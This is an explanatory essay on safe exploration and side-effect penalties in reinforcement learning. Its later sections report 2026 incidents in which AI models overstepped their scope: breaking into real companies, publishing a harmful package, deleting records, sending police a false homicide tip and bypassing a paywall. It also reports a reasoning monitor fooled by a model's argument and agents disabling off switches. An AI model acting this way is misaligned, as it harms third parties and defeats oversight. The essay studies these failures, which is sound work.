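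Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring safety separately from success. The environment gives the agent a reward for the task and charges it separate costs for unsafe events, and the designer sets a limit on each cost:

```
choose the policy π with the highest expected reward  J_r(π)
among those that satisfy  J_ci(π) ≤ d_i  for every cost i
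```

J_ci(π) is the policy's expected amount of cost i, and d_i is the limit. In the gem game, breaking the vase could have a cost of 1 and the limit could be 0, so the agent would have to walk around the vase.

The usual alternative to a limit is to subtract a fixed fine from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the weakness with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

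Safety Gym is a set of 18 simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects through clutter, and incur a cost when they do something unsafe, such as running into the clutter. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the trained agent's task performance and costs, along with its average cost over all of training. The average matters most for exploration. If an agent plays the gem game ten times, breaks the vase in each of the first five attempts and then learns to walk around it, its final cost is zero but its average cost is half a vase per attempt.

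The algorithms that OpenAI compared in 2019 are now mostly of historical interest. Methods that adjusted the fine during training did better than a more elaborate algorithm designed to respect the limits. The three measurements don't depend on the algorithm, so an evaluator could use them to test language models too.

Someone still has to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this only moves the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that agents could learn costs from human feedback, as they already learn rewards, and that costs should transfer better between tasks. For example, an agent should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. Transfer is plausible in that case, but less helpful in a game of coloured squares, where the agent can't recognise which objects the costs apply to.

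### Counting the possibilities that a broken vase removes

Krakovna and colleagues wanted a penalty that would cover vases even if nobody thought to list them. Their measure, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for putting states of the world out of its own reach:

```
reward for a step  =  task reward − β × d

d  =  (1 / |S|) × Σ max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )
                  x
```

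Here, s is the state after the action, and b is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The sum covers every state x, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, reach(b, x) is 1 if the agent can get from b to x at all, and 0 otherwise. The weight β determines how much the penalty matters.

The gem game has 16 reachable states. The baseline is the state the game would be in if the player had stood still instead of making its latest move.

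| Move | States within reach after standing still | States within reach after the move | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the gem | 16 | 15 | 1/16 |
| Breaking the vase | 15 | 8 | 7/16 |
| Any other move on either route | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

Picking up the gem rules out only the starting state, in which the player doesn't hold it. Breaking the vase rules out the seven states in which the player holds the gem and the vase is whole. The straight route therefore has a total penalty of 8/16, and the detour has one of 1/16.

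Suppose a win is worth 1 and each move subtracts 0.01. Without a penalty, the straight route is worth 0.96 and the detour 0.94. With β = 0.5, they are worth 0.71 and 0.91, so the agent takes the detour even though nobody has mentioned the vase. If β is above about 15, even the penalty for picking up the gem is too large, and an agent that can stand still without losing reward will do so.

This calculation assumes that the player could walk back out of the exit. If the exit ends the game, the last move puts all other states out of reach, so each route loses 15 of the 16 states in total and the penalty doesn't affect the choice between them. If the calculation includes resets or undo buttons, the player can always restore the vase, so breaking it has a penalty of zero.

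An evaluator could also hide the measure from the agent and use it to score recorded play. The ARC Prize Foundation already maps its levels as graphs of states and actions, which is the information the formula requires. After removing resets and undos, the evaluator could add up the states that an agent put out of reach and subtract the smallest loss possible on a winning route. In the gem game that minimum is 1/16, so an agent that breaks the vase would score 7/16 and one that takes the detour would score 0. This score would still treat all lost states as equally bad. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to give more weight to the states that people value more.

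An agent can use relative reachability to avoid damage only if it can predict what its actions will do. If an agent new to the environment has no rule for the blue square in its world model, it expects the square to survive being stepped on and calculates a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues' agents first explored for 9,000 episodes, with no limit on the damage they could do while learning which states were reachable.

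### Compared with what?

A simpler measure is based only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It fails because any irreversible change, large or small, gets the maximum penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, a player of the gem game already reaches the maximum by picking up the gem, so breaking the vase afterwards adds no penalty. In the box grid experiments, this measure never produced the safe route, while relative reachability did with every baseline.

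Relative reachability can still go wrong when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with two conveyor belts. One carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent heads for an unrelated goal. The other carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The table shows what agents did under a version of the measure that also counts a state as partly lost when it becomes slower to reach.

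| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi away from the person | Rescues the vase | Safe route |
| The agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Safe route |
| The agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase | Safe route |

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent stops the person from eating the sushi because nobody can restore it once it is eaten. The second baseline is what would have happened without the agent. The vase would have broken, so rescuing it counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to remove the penalty.

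The third baseline avoids both problems but can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase may break later but is still whole one step after the action. The comparison therefore has to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. The comparison also needs a harmless way for the agent to do nothing. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent that measures harm against that outcome has no reason to avoid spilling coffee on the seats.

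These difficulties matter less in ARC-AGI-3, where nothing changes until the player acts. An evaluator can compare each new state with the one before it, unless a game also moves other objects after every action.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost opportunities instead of lost states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

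```
penalty(s, a)  =  Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |
scale(s)       =  Σ Q_i(s, nothing)

new reward     =  R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
```

Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from extra reward i after taking action a in state s. In the gem game, one extra reward might give the agent points for standing beside an unbroken vase. Breaking the vase would reduce that Q_i to zero, so the agent would receive a penalty.

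The designer doesn't have to think of vases, however. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated extra rewards were enough to prevent side effects. They explain that the ability to achieve one goal is often linked to the ability to achieve others, so an action that makes many arbitrary goals harder to achieve will probably do the same to the one people care about.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without a penalty, because staying on improves its prospects for every goal. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the never-acted baseline, agents disabled an off switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered any change. But penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

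Turner and colleagues report two failures that matter for games. Their simplest agent disabled the off switch anyway, because it compared actions only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. When λ was above 1, agents never entered the goal cell, because entering it ended the episode and reduced every Q_i to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so the goal was worth 1 − λ, which is negative. The exit in the gem game poses the same difficulty.

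Recent work adapts these ideas to newer systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ during operation, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent violates its limits. Allowing any scoring function should make the method easier to use with language models, which don't come with Q-values. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) takes a simpler approach, sorting AI agents' actions into classes by how reversible they are.

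### Damage that spreads

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test in which damage can spread, unlike the single, immediate damage of a broken vase. The test takes place in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in blue areas or removing red patterns, and then leaves through an exit. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but disturbing one cell can destroy a whole pattern.

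To score side effects, the evaluator runs each level twice for the same number of steps, once with the agent and once without. It then averages the next 1,000 states of each run to smooth out randomness, and calculates the *earth-mover distance* between the two averages, which is how far the green cells in one would have to move to match the other. Moving a cell a short way adds little to the score, while destroying it adds as much as moving it a very long way.

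The trained agents became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early in training, as the agents stopped acting aimlessly, but then levelled off while the agents kept getting better at the task. An agent's efficiency was therefore a poor guide to how much damage it did.

Wainwright and Eckersley also tried penalising agents for each cell that differed from its starting state. This helped somewhat in levels where nothing else moved, although large penalties led agents to do almost nothing. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random, agents had an incentive to destroy the spawners to keep the grid as it was, as in the sushi problem.

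*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single extra reward function generated at random. The paper defined this reward on a learned, compressed description of the grid, because learning the values of random rewards over the full grid would have taken far too much experience. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the ordinary agent destroys green cells on its way to the goal, while the agent with the penalty leaves them intact.

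### An intact vase as evidence

None of these penalties distinguishes damage that people mind from changes they would welcome. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to infer the difference from the state of the room. If people have been living there and a fragile vase is still whole, they have probably been avoiding it.

Suppose the owner of the gem room crossed it once before the agent arrived. An owner who cares about the vase would have walked around it, while one who doesn't would have had a 90% chance of walking through it and breaking it. If the agent considered the two equally likely beforehand, the intact vase raises the probability that the owner cares from 0.5 to (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91.

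Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for many possible preferences at once. For each candidate reward function θ, it considers everything the person might have done in the past and adds up the probability of the histories that end in the present state s0:

```
p(s0 | θ)  =  Σ p(history | θ)      over all histories that end in s0
```

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely. In one experiment, the robot's stated reward was zero everywhere, but the room contained apple trees and a basket holding two apples. The robot inferred that the person wanted apples in the basket and began harvesting, while agents with the penalties did nothing. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that using up batteries was acceptable and kept the train going, which the penalties discouraged.

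The method fails when the past contains no evidence of what the person cares about. If the vase stands far from anywhere the person would have walked, it would be intact whether or not they cared about it, and the robot breaks it. The algorithm also needs the rules of the environment and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and an agent in an unfamiliar game has neither.

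The reasoning is also less reliable in a puzzle. Nobody lives in an ARC-AGI-3 level, and its designer arranged it to give the player something to change. If it contains an intact vase, the player may need to break it. An agent that has practiced a lot on such games might learn to ignore evidence that would matter in somebody's home.

### Explorers that try everything

How safe can a thorough explorer be? Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a discouraging result about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. Such an agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best that is possible from its current position, in any environment that a computer could simulate:

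```
V*(history) − Vπ(history)  →  0      with probability 1
```

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of what it does, Vπ, approaches the value of acting perfectly from now on, V\*. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because acting perfectly would not help it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an asymptotically optimal agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

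Cohen and colleagues showed that, with probability 1, any event such an agent could bring about either happens or becomes impossible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule out a course of action permanently. Suppose it stops trying one after a hundred attempts. Some computable environment would have looked exactly the same up to that point, but the next attempt there would lead to maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after every attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and below 1% after 500.

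One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested the idea, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. It also assumes unlimited time and no reset, so it doesn't imply that an agent playing a game for an hour is in danger. A reset removes the danger because the agent can recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that agents can always recover, which is true in games with resets.

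An agent can avoid the result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. Pressing the uncertain button once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops trying. It may miss the reward of 1, but it has weighed that possibility against the reward it would give up by trying again.

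One proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers to it. The mentor need not be an expert but must be trustworthy, because Mentee is only as safe as the mentor's exploration. In a test of goal inference, the mentor's moves could also reveal the goal, so the evaluator would have to count how often the agent asked the mentor for a move.

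A pessimistic agent instead picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, as Kazemipour and colleagues' agent did when it took the gold and left alone what could have been either a snake or treasure. How well this works depends on which outcomes the agent considers possible, since an agent that treats every floor tile as potentially deadly will never move.

Current language models seem to have the opposite weakness to Inq. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that they systematically explore too little in interactive tasks and commit to an approach too early. Exploring less probably causes less harm, but it also means keeping a wrong idea of the goal for longer. Ranking agents by harm alone would favour those that learned least, so a fair comparison needs agents that have learned about the same amount.

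## Agents that explore live computer systems under incomplete instructions

An agent working on a real computer is much like a player in the gem game. Someone gives it a task without mentioning most of what they would object to, and the agent has to find out what its commands do. The important difference is that there is no reset to restore what it breaks. In 2026, several AI systems did damage, or could have, while exploring live systems, and Anthropic published two long accounts of what its Claude models had been told and how they interpreted it.

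### Told that there was no internet

In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers seven test runs. Each run was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the exercise covered or where the model could look for the flag. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with nobody there to answer questions.

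| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | Published a harmful software package in a public repository, and entered a security company's database with login details that one installer leaked |
| An internal research model | It was inside a replica of the internet, and neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants | Broke into those machines, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
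| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them.

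In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it said that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

### Wrong about the world or wrong about what was allowed

An agent that breaks into a real company may have misjudged where it is or what it is allowed to do there. Similarly, a player in the gem game might step on the vase because it thinks the vase is painted on the floor, or because it thinks the owner won't mind. Telling the player that the vase is real should stop it in the first case, but shouldn't help in the second, because the player already knows that.

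Anthropic tested for this difference by *resampling*. It restarted a model from a point in the original run, edited what the model had just seen or thought, and counted how often the model continued.

Opus 4.7 made the second mistake. It identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target and the model could reach it from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

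The internal research model looks more like an example of the first. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. In reruns that started from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and never did when the sentence said that the environment was not real.

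Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Evidence that the internet was real, presented just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, whatever the evidence. It stopped taking the original route only when told directly that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its error can't have been only a mistaken belief that the environment was simulated, although a model that says "this may be real" may still think a simulation is more likely.

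Mythos 5 believed for a long time that it was in a simulation. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the run by itself, they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, but during the run the model clearly labelled about 1% that way. It called the internet "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and once an agent allows for a simulation that good, hardly any evidence can count against it. A perfect replica of the internet and the real one predict the same observations, so they are as hard to tell apart as "exit" and "gem to exit" on the original gem level.

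They are alike in another way too. In five places, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not. That was correct as far as the flag was concerned. The two worlds agree about what wins and disagree only about who gets hurt, and an agent that tracks only the win has no reason to find out which one it is in. (None of the five remarks came while it was weighing a harmful step.)

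According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access in a cyber test of Mythos 5, as was then its standard practice. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers also found similar results in models from other developers.

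### Reminders and a way out

Telling an agent its limits helps for a while. Anthropic inserted a message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task, and varied how recently Mythos 5 had read it.

| Model's turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A sentence at the start of a thirty-hour job is weak protection if three turns of the model's own activity can undo half its effect. Both errors seem to get worse as the model does more. When asked whether it might be affecting real systems, the model said yes less often the more it had done.

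Anthropic tried something simpler with the internal research model. It changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone in every rerun. When reruns started from the later point when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of them. Much of the model's apparent determination to attack seems to have come from having no other way to finish the task.

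### A form that nobody had ruled out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

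Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid sending forms in general. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

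The tip arrived on July 18. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website's records had it marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic did not discover what had happened until September 28 and told the police in early October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic interprets Haiku's action as an attempt to produce example content, not to mislead anyone. I find that plausible, and it makes the case useful for studying goal inference. "Perform an example task on this page" has an obvious measure of success, submitting the form, and Haiku achieved it. Nothing in the account suggests that Haiku thought the website was fake. Its mistake was either to treat a list of forbidden actions as complete or to decide that a false murder tip isn't destructive. Amodei and colleagues object to penalising side effects such as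 broken vases one at a time, and their objection applies to this list too.

In another case, a researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project, and the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) appears to describe the same incident. It reports that the data were aggregate vote counts and that the model neither saw nor changed any voter registration records. The model correctly inferred that the researcher wanted the data but misjudged what the researcher would have agreed to in order to get them.

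Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", where the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches this behaviour.

### How often models overstep

Since the incidents, Anthropic has built tests for this kind of behaviour. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 overstepped roughly 30% of the time.

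In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had said the same on the real internet, so the statement is poor evidence of how a model would behave there and doesn't justify discounting the harmful actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The reasoning can also mislead automatic monitors. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument.

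Rates also depend heavily on how strongly the test encourages the behavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests, reports on coding tests in which testers wrote the start of the model's response. Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of these tests, and the older Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%. Monitoring of the model's actual output found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million. The percentages measure different things, because the tests estimate what a model does once it is in a bad situation, while the monitoring also reflects how rarely it gets into one.

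### What a question is worth

None of these agents stopped to ask. Whether they should have depends on what an answer would have been worth, and a theory from 2016 makes this precise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the observer only watches. In the cooperative version, the person and the agent play a game together and earn the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is:

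```
both players maximise   E[ Σ γ^t × R(s_t, person's action, agent's action; θ) ]
                            t

θ  describes what the person wants. The person knows θ.
   The agent starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ.
```

The agent therefore treats whatever the person does as evidence about θ. The person may do better by acting informatively than by doing the job as efficiently as they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the agent's current beliefs about θ, so the agent doesn't have to reason separately about earlier events. Asking a question is another possible action, which takes up the person's time and changes the agent's beliefs.

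Suppose that in the gem game the top row is blocked, so the agent can only bring out the gem by going across the vase and breaking it. The gem is worth 10 to the owner. Breaking the vase reduces that value by 30 if the owner cares about it, and by nothing otherwise. Asking the owner a question reduces it by 2, and the owner answers truthfully. Let p be the agent's probability that the owner cares about the vase.

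```
act   =  10 − 30p             take the gem out and break the vase
ask   =  10 × (1 − p) − 2     go ahead only if the owner says yes
wait  =  0                    leave the gem where it is
```

| p | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | −17 | −1 | 0 | Wait |

Asking is best when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. Below that range, the answer is too likely to be "go ahead" for asking to be worthwhile, and above it, the answer is too likely to be "no". At p = 0.3, the agent's expected value is 1 if it decides by itself and 7 if it can ask without penalty, so it should ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 6.

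If the agent has nobody to ask, it should act when p is below 1/3 and wait otherwise. If it also expects to lose 10 for giving up, it will prefer to act whenever p is below 2/3, even though the owner's interests haven't changed. Anthropic's promise not to penalise the internal research model for ending its task may have worked by removing such a penalty.

The calculation is reliable only if p is accurate. During the follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. If finishing the task is worth 10, a 5% risk is too much once the possible harm exceeds 200, but a 1% risk is too much only once the harm exceeds 1,000. Lowering the estimate therefore had the same effect as deciding that the harm mattered less. An agent can also fail to consider a possibility. If Haiku never considered that anybody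 would mind a made-up tip, then its p was 0, and the calculation gave it no reason to ask a question.

### Counting the questions too

Asking about everything isn't a solution either. If p is 0.01, a question saves the owner 0.2 units on average but uses up 2, so an agent that asks before each of fifty such steps leaves the owner 90 units worse off on average. A general question can be worth asking when a specific one isn't. If "do you mind about vases?" settles the matter for ten rooms, it is worth asking whenever p exceeds 0.01.

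A benchmark that tests when agents ask questions has to count both unnecessary questions and failures to ask when needed. Suppose four imaginary agents each face 100 of these blocked rooms, and the owner cares about the vase in 20 of them. The selective agent asks in 30 rooms, including all 20 where the owner cares.

| Agent | Gems delivered | Unwelcome breakages | Questions | Value to the owners |
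|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 100 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Always asks | 80 | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Asks selectively | 80 | 0 | 30 | 740 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank the first agent highest, and one that counted only harm would give the other three the same score. The ranking also depends on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 5 instead of 2, always asking scores 300, which is lower than the score for never asking.

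Current models seem to err mostly as the first agent does, and the incidents fit the pattern of acting too early that Dai and colleagues found. In Anthropic's tests, models often continued despite further evidence about the environment, when a plain statement from a person would have stopped them. This suggests that asking a question would have helped considerably.

### What instruction-free games predict here

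In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has nobody to ask, and a reset repairs all damage. The penalty for a broken vase in the calculation above is therefore zero, so acting is worth 10 at every value of p, and asking a question isn't worth even a small penalty. Waiting scores nothing, so a good player of these games is right to press the unfamiliar button.

Some of the skill agents practice in games should still carry over to live systems. The internal research model ran experiments to find out what kind of world it was in, as a careful player would, but it then read the results in the way that let it continue. Games give an agent little practice at resisting this, because a player with a convenient but wrong idea of the goal soon finds that the level hasn't ended. On a live system, a flag counts wherever it came from, so an agent can capture one without discovering a similar mistake.

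Puzzle games also follow the convention that everything the player can reach is part of the puzzle. Opus 4.7 inferred that a company was in scope partly because the company was reachable, and the internal research model took strangers' machines for other contestants' targets. Both guesses would have been sensible in a game. It is unclear whether training on games and exercises taught the models to guess this way. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definite cause. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on. That search concerned how models read evidence about their surroundings, so it does not show whether training shaped their assumptions about what they may access.

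None of the studies of ARC-AGI-3 or DiG-bench described above correlates game scores with unrequested actions on live systems. Opus 5, which has results of both kinds, was the strongest model on DiG-bench but overstepped in roughly 30% of attempts at Anthropic's replication. So a model can do well at games without instructions and still take harmful actions at a high rate, but results from one model can't show whether the two are correlated.

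Even a correlation between higher game scores and less biased reasoning across many models could be misleading. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally become less common from one production model to the next, and game scores rose steeply over the same period. Newer models would look better on both measures even if the two abilities were unrelated. A fairer comparison would test models of similar general ability, or one model before and after training on games, in a system that appears live and has a limit they could break, a person they could ask and a way to stop.
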